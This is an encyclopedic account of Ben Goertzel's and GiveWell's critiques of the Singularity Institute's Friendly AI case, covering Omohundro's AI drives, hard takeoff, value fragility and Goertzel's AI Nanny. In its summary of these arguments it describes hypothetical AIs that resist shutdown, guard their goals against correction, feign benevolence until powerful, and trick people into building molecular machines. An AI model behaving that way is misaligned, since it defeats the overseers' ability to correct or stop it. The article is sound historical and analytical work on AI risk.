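# Ben Goertzel's and GiveWell's critiques of the Singularity Institute, 2010–2012

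## The Singularity Institute and its argument for Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was a small American non-profit that worked on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Its researchers argued that such a machine, built without a worked-out theory of how to give it safe goals, could destroy humanity as a side effect of doing something else. They wanted to develop the theory before anyone built the machine. Two people who took the subject seriously publicly disputed this argument. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and former research director of the institute, did so in October 2010, and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, did so in May 2012.

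### The institute around 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 and was still its central thinker in 2010. He coined the term "Friendly AI", which refers both to an AI whose goals are compatible with human values and to the theory needed to build one. His early treatise *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* tried to describe the design of such an AI.

Most people learned about the institute through its public activities. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and had close ties to Less Wrong, a discussion site that grew up around the Sequences, Yudkowsky's large collection of online essays on rationality. The site's readers and the institute's supporters overlapped so much that Karnofsky published his 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, only there, assuming that everyone who would care about it would see it.

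In February 2011, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and other members of the institute's staff. According to his notes, the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Three others got room, board and $1,500 a month, and the remaining visiting fellows got only room and board. These figures were rough, but Willey later supplied an exact figure of $631,794 for the institute's gross receipts in 2009.

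Nobody at the Singularity Institute was building an AGI. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books, Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications, and the theoretical work centred on how a program could keep rewriting its own source code while holding to one overall goal. The staff described this work as groundwork. A project to build a Friendly AI, if they ever reached that point, might cost several million dollars a year. They had no immediate plans for more money. They named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as another donor besides Thiel. By their account, he had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had not found one.

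### Why an AGI would pursue goals

The fullest statement of those ideas is Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work across all domains at or above the human level, as opposed to AI built for one task such as chess.

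The institute did not claim to know when AGI would arrive. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) conceded that the field had often underestimated its problem since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, whose organisers expected a significant advance from one summer's work. But they also cited better algorithms, more corporate research money, faster hardware, enormous datasets and findings from neuroscience as reasons to expect progress. They concluded that a safety strategy should allow for AGI in the medium term. Karnofsky, summarising the institute's position in 2012, gave a range of 20 to 100 years. The institute's argument depends only on there being a real chance that AGI will be built before the theory needed to make it safe is ready.

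The ability to do intellectual work does not by itself give a machine a reason to harm anyone. To explain why such a machine could be dangerous, the institute relied on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in the proceedings of the first AGI conference, which Goertzel co-edited. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation he gave in Memphis in March 2008, explains the idea with a chess robot.

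Omohundro counted a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system works inside. A robot whose goal is to win chess games can't win any while switched off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own scoring, and it will act to prevent one. More computers and energy would let it play more games, or better ones, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives no weight to the harm this does to whoever had them before. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives," meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

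He also had a reason to expect that such a system would end up with one consistent goal. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action a with the highest sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o|a) × U(o), where U(o) is the outcome's score and P(o|a) is the probability that the action leads to it. An agent that behaves otherwise can lose resources and get nothing in return. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up anywhere he likes better. Competition in markets and in nature tends to remove such flaws, but only those that some competitor has found and exploited. A machine that can inspect its own code would have an incentive to remove all of them, as long as the repair used fewer resources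 than it saved.

Omohundro argued that once a machine had a utility function, it would try to protect it from change. A system that loves books, for example, would have a reason to resist being reprogrammed to burn them, because it would then destroy what it now values. He allowed a few exceptions. One, which he credited to Shulman, is a machine that gives itself the added goal of retaliating so that rivals will believe its threats.

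Omohundro's argument depends heavily on his initial definition of a system as one that chooses actions in the world to reach a goal. The drives follow fairly directly from that definition, but he did not show that a very capable system has to fit it, and Karnofsky later based his main proposal on this gap. The institute's wording was a little looser than Omohundro's. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that "many" AIs would converge toward maximising some goal.

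### Why it would get its way

Yudkowsky thought people misjudge what intelligence can do because they picture the wrong scale. They compare Einstein with an ordinary person, when it is more useful to compare an ordinary person with a mouse. On a scale from amoeba to human, he wrote, the distance from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot. Humans beat lions through intelligence, not by growing better claws.

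Physics also allows minds much faster than ours. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and signals travel along nerve fibres at half a millionth of the speed of light. A mind a million times faster than a human one would do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds.

To the objection that an AI would still have to wait for slow human labour, Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical scenario. The AI works out how to design proteins that fold into useful shapes, emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise to order, and pays or tricks someone to get the delivered vials mixed. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. He estimated that the process would take about a week. The scenario answers the objection by describing one way to avoid the delay, and a smarter planner might find others. It is worth little as a forecast, and Yudkowsky had warned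 a few pages earlier that every added detail makes a story less probable.

The statistician I. J. Good had explained in 1965 how a machine might get so far ahead: "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". This process later became known as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each version is better able to make the next. The research organisation Forethought, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky in 2001.

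AI research around 2008 was slow, and many people took this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a Chicago sports field in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. When k is below 1, every reaction dies away. The team piled up graphite and uranium a layer at a time, and Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. On 2 December they let k rise to 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. A neutron generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so two minutes held 1,200 generations, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is roughly 2. The doubling took this long only because a small share of neutrons arrive some seconds late. Without them, the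 intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Let k be the average number of further improvements that each self-improvement makes possible. If k is 0.9994, the chain has an expected length of 1/(1 − k), or about 1,700 improvements, but if k is 1.0006, the expected total is unlimited. A research programme could move gradually from one value to the other without anyone noticing a change in its rate of work.

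The comparison with uranium shows that steady input can produce a sudden jump, but not that minds behave the same way. The 2010 summary gives one reason they might not, which is that the easiest improvements come first and returns then diminish. Yudkowsky and colleagues still expected a fast rise, for two reasons. If software is the bottleneck, there may be a surplus of cheap hardware to run many fast copies of the right program by the time someone writes it. Humans, as the first species able to produce a technological civilisation, may also be the least intelligent species that could.

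A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI that happens too fast for people to react. Yudkowsky described one that takes "weeks or less". He admitted that he had no confirmed theory from which to calculate the odds, but his opinion was that sharp jumps are "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability". He also made an engineering argument that does not depend on this opinion. He argued that a safety plan should assume a hard takeoff because a plan designed for a fast rise would also work for a slow one, but not the reverse, just as a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars.

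If the fast case is right, a single project may determine the outcome for all life that began on Earth. Yudkowsky called this the first-mover effect. He argued that the outcome depends mostly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some threshold, because an unfriendly mind could wipe out the human species and a friendly one could prevent any hostile successor.

### Why most goals leave no room for people

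In Yudkowsky's argument, the danger comes from an AI's indifference to people rather than from hostility. He argued that a powerful system would rearrange matter to suit its target, and unless that target specifically provided for people, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". The 2010 summary makes the same point about energy, arguing that an AI that harvested all available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own purposes would make human survival unlikely even without any ill will. Yudkowsky criticized people who predicted robot armies as strongly as people who predicted a cure for cancer, because he thought both skipped from what a machine could do to what it would do. He called this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after an imaginary futurist who reasons that because a superintelligence could bake a city-sized cheesecake, the future will be full of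 them.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that it is hard to give a machine a good goal. Luke Muehlhauser was by then the institute's executive director. They imagined a genie with unlimited power that will enforce any moral theory exactly as stated, for ever, throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one moment. If told to minimise suffering, its most efficient method would be to kill everyone painlessly. If told to satisfy human desires, it would find that people's desires conflict and that it would be easier to rewire everybody to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

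Yudkowsky's chapter also shows how the genie's failure can arise in ordinary engineering. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and basing their values on that recognition. Yudkowsky compared this to a well-known story about an army project, though he could find no first-hand report of it and said it might be apocryphal. A neural network learned to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest and passed all its makers' tests, but then failed at the Pentagon. The tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that had learned to value smiles might likewise behave well while pleasing people was the only way to get them, and later, with more power, cover the galaxy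 in tiny smiling faces. Hibbard objected that the tank analogy does not carry over to reinforcement learning in general, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, and that his own design had a second layer in which people's agreement corrects the machine's idea of happiness.

Testing an AI is less reassuring than testing in other fields, because the test differs from the real situation in the one respect that matters, how powerful the machine is. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that an unsafe AI might act benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, because it could not pursue its goals if its makers destroyed it.

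The Singularity Institute, a small charity, thought this the most important problem it could work on because it saw failure as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Yudkowsky took this definition from a 2001 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He described two ways in which an attempt at Friendly AI could fail. In a technical failure, the code does not do what its makers think it will, as with the machine that values smiles. In a philosophical failure, the makers set out to build the wrong thing, such as an AI that imposes their favourite political system, so it would help nobody even if it worked.

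### Why the theory had to come first

The institute considered other precautions weak. It argued that operators could not count on switching off, rewriting or overpowering a machine smarter than they were, and that the machine could seize a "reward button". Regulation also looked difficult. Yudkowsky pointed out that bomb-makers need enriched uranium, while AI needs only computers, which are everywhere. The 2010 summary adds that the benefits of AI would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. Yudkowsky considered an AI that does not want to hurt anyone the indispensable protection, and any other precaution an extra.

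The goal protection that Omohundro described, a threat when a machine's goals are bad, could help a machine with good goals keep them while it rewrote itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not now want people to die. In the same way, a machine with good goals would reject changes that would spoil them, provided it could correctly predict what each change would do.

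That proviso is why the institute wanted proof. An AI might make a million successive changes to its code, and none of them must be catastrophic. Yudkowsky took his model from chip design, where engineers guide a theorem-proving program to a formal proof that a chip with 155 million transistors works as intended, since nobody can patch the chip after it ships. The institute hoped for strong guarantees, but only about what an AI is trying to do. For example, an inspection of the chess computer Deep Blue's code might show that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones, though nobody can prove that it will beat Garry Kasparov.

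The 2010 summary suggests that an AI might learn values by studying people, and perhaps aim at what we would tell it to do if we knew everything it knew and could think as fast. It does not propose a fixed list of rules, noting that an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

All this would take years, and Yudkowsky doubted that mainstream AI was moving in a useful direction. Neural networks were opaque even to the people who used them. Programs evolved by trial and selection usually did what their makers wanted but might also do something else. Faster computers made the problem worse because they let people build AI with less understanding and didn't make it safer. People could survive failing at both AGI and Friendly AI, or succeeding at both, but had to avoid succeeding at AGI while failing at Friendly AI. In 2012 supporters were referring Karnofsky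 to a newer statement of the basics, Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which took a similar position. Muehlhauser and Helm cite it for the view that giving an AI the right goals before it outgrows human control may be the only lasting solution.

The texts differ in how sure they sound. The 2010 summary speaks of a broad range of designs that "could cause human extinction", whereas the 2008 chapter calls the result "fatal for us" once an AI with molecular technology has the wrong target. Neither puts a number on the chance that an AGI built without the theory would end that way, and Goertzel took up the strongest reading. The public exchange then ran over 21 months:

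- **October 2010:** Goertzel publishes his rejection of what he calls the institute's "Scary Idea".
- **May 2011:** Karnofsky and Tallinn debate the institute's case, and later make the transcript public.
- **May 2012:** Karnofsky posts his critique on Less Wrong.
- **June 2012:** Yudkowsky replies.
- **July 2012:** Muehlhauser replies for the institute.

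## Ben Goertzel's rejection of the "Scary Idea"

In 2008, Goertzel's small AI company, Novamente, and the institute jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that used code spun out from Novamente. The institute gave him the title Director of Research, but as Goertzel explained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. His connection to the institute weakened when Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as its leader. After the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its focus, Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. In *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a Less Wrong thread about his post, a reader noticed that his profile on the institute's website still called him Director of Research.

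Goertzel wrote the post of 29 October 2010 in response to hostile comments on his blog. Shortly before, he had described his AGI project there, and people influenced by the institute had filled the comments with warnings that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone. Some hoped OpenCog would fail. One, who Goertzel thought probably had no direct link to the institute, wrote that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

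### The claim and its four premises

Goertzel used "Scary Idea" to mean the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". The word "involuntary" excludes cases where people choose to become something more than human, as he hoped to do.

Goertzel agreed with Bostrom that AGI is a potential existential risk. He thought the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI built for single tasks, and he expected AGI to help protect people from those. He disagreed with the institute about how likely AGI was to cause a disaster, and about whether researchers like him should stop work because of that risk.

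He also complained that he could not find a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea anywhere, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics. So he put one together from what people around the institute had told him:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to drift quickly into something with little or no respect for them.
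3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design is very likely to produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion follows from these premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but was not convinced of it, and he doubted that human value is particularly fragile. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person. He had no strong sense of the odds of different outcomes if a takeoff started from an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He expected experiments with early systems to show which features mattered.

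### From possible to likely

Goertzel wrote that "pointing out that something scary is possible" is very different from arguing that it is likely. A single coherent story is enough to show that a disaster could happen, but showing that it probably will requires estimating the odds of each step. In his summary of the argument, an unproven AGI will probably have a hard takeoff, and the takeoff will then probably go badly. If each of these two steps had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of both would be 49 per cent. A much smaller risk would justify the institute's research, but even 49 per cent doesn't support telling a researcher that he will almost certainly kill everyone if he succeeds.

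In the Less Wrong thread, one commenter argued from ordinary experience with software that disaster was likely. Even accounting programs nearly always have faults in whatever their developers did not test, the commenter reasoned, so a self-improving AGI would probably have faults in the part that keeps it from killing people. Others added that a full test might itself set off the takeoff. The main opponent replied that developers could test the machine under restraint and let it improve in controlled steps. The software argument makes it likely that a first AGI would have faults, but it doesn't show that they would be fatal. That depends on how fast the machine gains power and how much a small error in its values matters.

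Many participants fell back on the argument that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves attention if it is bad enough. One commenter compared this with a theorem about climate change by the economist Martin Weitzman. It shows that when someone is unsure which probability distribution is right and averages over many candidates, the average can give extreme outcomes so much weight that the expected cost becomes infinite. The writer Jim Manzi objected that, by this reasoning, people should spend all their money on whichever risk they understood least. The commenter agreed with Manzi that ignorance about AGI is no reason to spend more on it. Another participant replied that the institute was not arguing from ignorance, because it claimed to have good reasons to think Friendliness is hard.

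Nobody in the thread could point to a document that set out those reasons in the form Goertzel wanted. The closest was Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, but one reader searched it and didn't find the argument laid out. On 1 November a Less Wrong member posted a longer list of requests, *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010). The member wanted the SIAI to address the downsides of slowing AI research, the odds of a gradual rise in intelligence compared with an explosion, and whether intelligence would be dangerous without something like advanced nanotechnology to act through.

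### Whether a random mind would care about people

People at the institute often pictured a space of all possible minds, with human minds in one tiny corner, where a mind picked at random would almost certainly want something unrelated to people. When Goertzel interviewed Michael Anissimov, a long-time institute staff member, Anissimov asked him whether he would rather base an AI on Hitler or Gandhi. A commenter on *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* thought this understated the problem, because a failed AI would be more like Cthulhu, the monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, than Hitler.

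Goertzel objected that nobody yet understands how intelligence and empathy are related. He suggested that a mind with enough real-world intelligence might acquire a "sense of connectedness with the universe" that keeps it from crushing other beings, though he was no more certain of this than of the opposite. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) describes the researcher Mark Waser's much stronger view that Friendly AI is essentially inevitable, because greater intelligence brings greater cooperation.

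A participant in the Less Wrong thread defended a similar view, arguing that an AGI would gain only once from destroying people but could gain indefinitely by cooperating with them. Another commenter cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still benefit from trade. Since no one can do everything at once, the stronger party gains by leaving some of the work to a weaker partner.

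According to the replies, this principle holds only under two conditions. First, trading must take fewer resources than doing the job yourself, and a very fast machine might lose more by waiting for slow humans than it gained from their work. Second, the stronger party must be unable to take the weaker one apart and build a better partner from the pieces. A machine able to rearrange matter could do this, although human traders can't. These replies seem right, so trade would protect people only while they and the machines were roughly equal in power, and would fail at about the time people most needed protection.

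Goertzel returned to the subject in a written exchange with Muehlhauser that ran from January to March 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel's practical definition of intelligence was "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and by that definition such a machine could be brilliant. Yet he felt that the goal itself was stupid and somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser answered that a system's goals are logically separate from its ability to achieve them. He thought the machine would be unlikely to give up its goal, for the reasons Omohundro had given.

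Goertzel then questioned whether anyone could build such a machine. Working everything out from explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real intelligence might have to run partly on processes that no stated goal controls. It might then drift from some goals toward others, and he guessed that it would drift away from silly ones. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, but pointed out that the institute had none for the opposite view, although it paid people to work on such questions full-time.

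Even if Goertzel was right about drift, it would offer little reassurance, because a machine that drifts away from a goal involving Mickey Mouse might also drift away from kindness. He had also assumed the opposite in a 2011 essay a few months earlier. There he considered whether an AI built to protect humanity might abandon its task, and saw "no reason why it would automatically be inclined to modify these goals".

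His better objection was that nobody proposes to build a random mind. According to Goertzel, Salamon told a class he was teaching at Rutgers University in 2010 that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the random-mind argument. He replied that he and others meant to build a mind with a roughly human-like design and friendly-looking goals, raise it with care and bring it into society. The share of friendly minds among all possible ones is weak evidence about a mind that people have tried to make friendly. The random-mind argument does show that friendliness won't arise without deliberate effort. But to predict disaster from a deliberate attempt, the institute also needed to show that an almost friendly mind would be about as bad as one that wasn't friendly at all.

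### Whether human value is fragile

Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that any future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morals, and from the standards by which people revise their morals, "will contain almost nothing of worth". His best-known example is boredom. A powerful mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky compared this with getting nine of the ten digits in a phone number right, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent like the person you wanted.

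Goertzel answered that human value seemed fairly robust to him, since it had changed over time, already took many forms and would keep changing alongside AGI and other technology. A commenter in the Less Wrong thread thought he had misread the claim. The commenter said the main worry was that putting even roughly human values into a machine is very difficult, not that those values would rapidly fall apart once a machine had them. AGI programmers, the commenter added, tend to underestimate the difficulty and settle for crude approximations. Another reader pointed out that human values have changed over generations, among people who are reluctant to change them, whereas an AGI might remake itself in weeks.

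Both replies are fair. People have revised their values and still led lives they found worth living. But they already had the full set of human values, and no one has ever written that set down for a different kind of mind.

The Less Wrong post *On the fragility of values* considers a machine that maximises W + U, where U is a score that captures everything people value and W is an unwanted extra term between 0 and 1. If the machine picks a world x when the best world by human standards is y, then W(x) + U(x) must be at least W(y) + U(y), so U(y) − U(x) can be at most W(x) − W(y), which is at most 1. People therefore lose no more than one unit of U, however powerful the machine is. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out in full, and that the fragility lies in the initial definition. One commenter doubted that even the definition is so fragile, because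 many of the things people care about, perhaps including autonomy, may be useful mainly as means to other ends, so a machine might preserve them even if they were not among its specified goals.

Goertzel considered human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and thought people grasped it mostly through habit and empathy instead of explicit rules. Yudkowsky held a similar view, but took it as a reason to hold back until someone had a theory. Goertzel concluded that people should teach values to a machine by living and working with it.

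Large language models have since given the argument some evidence to draw on. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 followed instructions and kept within moral limits well enough that some people thought the institute's researchers should admit that the problem was easier than they had expected. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) gives a careful version of this case. Barnett argued that researchers had thought it very hard to produce a usable statement of what people value, and that GPT-4 could now stand in for much of that statement by answering questions about right and wrong. He did not claim that the institute had expected AIs to be unable to understand human values.

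Defenders of the institute reply that a machine can know human values without holding them. Failed predictions will keep giving a machine evidence to correct its false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects wrong goals. Its trainers can penalise only the bad behaviour they notice. The defenders also argue that the more powerful a machine is, the more accurate the definition of human values has to be, because a strong optimiser will search out strange cases that ordinary questions never cover.

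Barnett accepted the distinction between knowing human values and caring about them, so the two sides agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. The institute's early example of a machine that can't tell human happiness from tiny smiling faces is outdated as an account of what machines can recognize, since a language model can easily tell them apart. People still dispute whether a far more capable machine would act on what it knows. Goertzel was right to doubt that programmers would have to write out human values by hand, though he had imagined machines learning them by growing up among people, and language models learned them mostly from text.

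Even if Yudkowsky was right about fragility, that would not establish the whole Scary Idea. A future that is nearly worthless by human standards might still have people in it. To predict extinction, the institute also needed its argument that a machine indifferent to people would seek the resources they live on.

### The case for going ahead

Goertzel thought avoiding work on AGI would be "an extremely bad idea", because many people die each day and he expected advanced AGI to help cure disease and greatly extend life. He joked that if his critics could accuse him of committing the Holocaust, he could accuse them of killing his grandmother.

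A commenter in the thread estimated that each day of delay would mean 150,000 deaths, or about 55 million a year. This generously assumes that AGI would end death as soon as it arrived. Even on that assumption, with about seven billion people alive in 2010, a year's delay would save lives overall if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The grandmother argument therefore works only if the risk of extinction is very small or delay does little to reduce it. Goertzel doubted that delay was achievable, because he thought humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress whatever he did with his own career.

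Goertzel and Pitt expected bans on AGI to fail. Before a dramatic demonstration of AGI, they argued, no government would give up useful products such as search engines and trading systems, and even experts could not clearly separate those from early AGI. After such a demonstration, the benefits would be too obvious and the work too easy to hide for a ban to hold. A ban that some countries ignored might be worse than none, since it would shift development to the places least concerned with ethics. They thought a guarantee of Friendliness was out of reach, and proposed ways to improve the odds, such as teaching an AGI ethics in stages and keeping people closely involved while it first improves itself. They also wanted AGI sooner, before the world had so much computing infrastructure that careless developers could build it by brute force.

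Goertzel worried much more about "nasty humans" using early AGI for massive destruction than about a hard takeoff. He also thought such people might hastily build a superhuman AGI "that then does bad things of its own volition". One Less Wrong commenter asked how this differed from the Scary Idea. Another replied that if nuclear weapons are dangerous because someone may fire them, the world can police who has them, but if a nuclear reaction might set the whole atmosphere on fire, it doesn't matter who starts it. Goertzel's fear of misuse resembles the first danger, but his hastily built AGI resembles the second. He thus conceded that a careless design could be deadly in itself, so his disagreement with the institute was partly about how much care is enough.

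### The AGI Nanny

The 2010 post briefly mentions an "AGI Nanny" as one thing humanity might choose to build after studying early systems. Less than a year later, Goertzel was taking the idea seriously, though reluctantly. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagined an AGI perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would hold back the Singularity, the point at which superhuman AI transforms the world, while people worked out how to make it go well. He gave it these built-in goals, among others:

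- avoid changing its own goals, or rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- prevent technologies that would interfere with its other goals;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- listen to thoughtful people who think it is misinterpreting its goals.

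Goertzel argued that nobody can stop technology, that small groups will be able to do increasing damage with it, and that people will become less able to keep watch. He thought a permanent freeze would be undesirable and that a nanny should be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to launch a good Singularity. He called both the nanny idea and government "odious", and asked critics for a less odious alternative that was still realistic.

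He openly acknowledged the weaknesses. Installing a nanny would require either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or one group acting without everyone else's permission. The nanny might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of listening to people who say it has misinterpreted them. Someone might also spot a fatal flaw just after it was switched on, an objection he answered only with "Oops."

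According to *Nanny AI*, a reference page on Less Wrong, Muehlhauser and Salamon of the institute replied that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. In the 2012 dialogue, Goertzel complained that they had asserted this without explaining it. He thought a nanny could be well above human intelligence without being designed to rewrite itself radically, which would avoid the problem of keeping its goals stable through many rewrites.

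Muehlhauser expected Omohundro's drives to make an advanced AI want to improve itself, whatever its designers intended. Goertzel replied that Omohundro's argument relies on evolution and applies only to a population of AIs competing for resources, whereas a nanny AI would have no rivals. This is only partly right. Omohundro did use competition to explain why systems become consistent in what they want, but his chess robot would have a reason to resist being switched off even without rivals. The same reasoning applies to Goertzel's nanny, which would have explicit goals and choose whatever actions best achieved them. Its ban on changing itself might hold, but only if its designers had specified the ban correctly, so the institute's objection has some force. Still, a machine that never rewrites itself avoids one of the hardest problems the institute had set itself.

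Goertzel developed the proposal further in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, which also considers a nanny designed to prevent the Singularity forever.

### Whether Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil agreed with him

Goertzel wrote that most other knowledgeable futurists who had close contact with the institute's views also rejected the Scary Idea. He named Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but gave no references.

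Hanson replied in *Goertzel on Friendly AI* that he doubted one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. Even if it could, he thought it unlikely that a provably friendly design would restrain it, and less likely still that the design would come from a small, secretive team. Goertzel was right that Hanson rejected the institute's picture, but Hanson's own view was bleaker than Goertzel's. He expected machine intelligence to help speed up economic growth suddenly, and competition to produce future creatures whose values differ from ours and whose behaviour we would dislike. "In this sense," he wrote, he saw "a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI as likely". He saw little point in trying to prevent it any time soon, because a world government strong enough to do so seemed riskier.

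The evidence on Bostrom's view is thin. When a Less Wrong reader asked for a source, someone cited an essay by Bostrom on the ethics of advanced AI, which urges caution. Others pointed out that Goertzel urged caution too, and that the essay did not settle whether Bostrom thought an AGI built without a theory of Friendliness would probably end the human race. Nobody in the thread cited a statement by Bostrom rejecting the idea.

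Goertzel's essay on the AI Nanny offers some indirect support in Kurzweil's case. It describes Kurzweil's policy of "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up selected dangerous technologies while developing the rest. Someone who thought AGI research would almost certainly kill everyone would be unlikely to settle for that, but the policy concerns technology in general and doesn't address the Scary Idea itself. Of the three people named, the evidence is clear only for Hanson.

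### The 2012 dialogue

Goertzel still held the basic opinion of his post at the time of his exchange with Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser began with a long list of points he thought they agreed on: AGI was likely within the century and would completely transform the world; it was a potential existential risk, but might also be the best thing that ever happened to people if they handled it wisely; and getting a good result would take careful effort.

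Muehlhauser suspected that he and Goertzel differed about how to reason. He favoured what he called technical rationality, which draws on logic, probability theory, decision theory and research on how human thinking goes wrong. Goertzel used probability in his own AI designs, but objected that the theorems that identify it as the correct way to reason assume unlimited computing power. Muehlhauser replied that it was an ideal for limited minds to approximate. Some readers trusted Goertzel's judgement on AI less because of his talk of cosmic harmony and his belief in psychic phenomena. But neither is relevant to his complaint that the institute had never published an argument for its most alarming claim.

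That complaint took up much of the exchange. Goertzel said people kept telling him he would find the argument on Less Wrong, scattered and implicit, if he studied the site long enough. Anissimov had promised a systematic version after the 2010 post but had not delivered it. In the institute's new introductory paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value". Goertzel found this almost too obvious to dispute, and much milder than what the institute's people told him in conversation. He said that when he challenged them, they retreated to saying that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

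Goertzel asked the institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a widely shared intuition with no such argument behind it. He wanted an argument as careful as the philosopher David Chalmers's recent paper on the plausibility of a Singularity, though it did not have to be mathematical. He said he would stop his work if anyone showed him by rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

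Muehlhauser largely gave Goertzel what he asked for. He said the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write clear arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response". On 31 March 2012, less than three weeks later, a draft summary of the Scary Idea appeared on Less Wrong, titled "Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default".

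## GiveWell's decision not to recommend the institute

Goertzel wanted to know whether the institute's argument was sound, while several donors asked GiveWell whether to give the institute money. GiveWell looks for outstanding places to give and publishes its full analysis to help donors decide, according to South Park Commons' *AI Summarizes Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell and was its co-executive director.

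The institute was at first outside GiveWell's scope. GiveWell concentrated on fields such as international aid, where a charity usually repeats something that has worked before. The case for handing out bed nets against malaria, for example, drew on several randomised trials and on national campaigns with similar results. Nobody had made an AGI safe, so GiveWell had no such record to examine for the institute.

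### First impressions, 2010 and 2011

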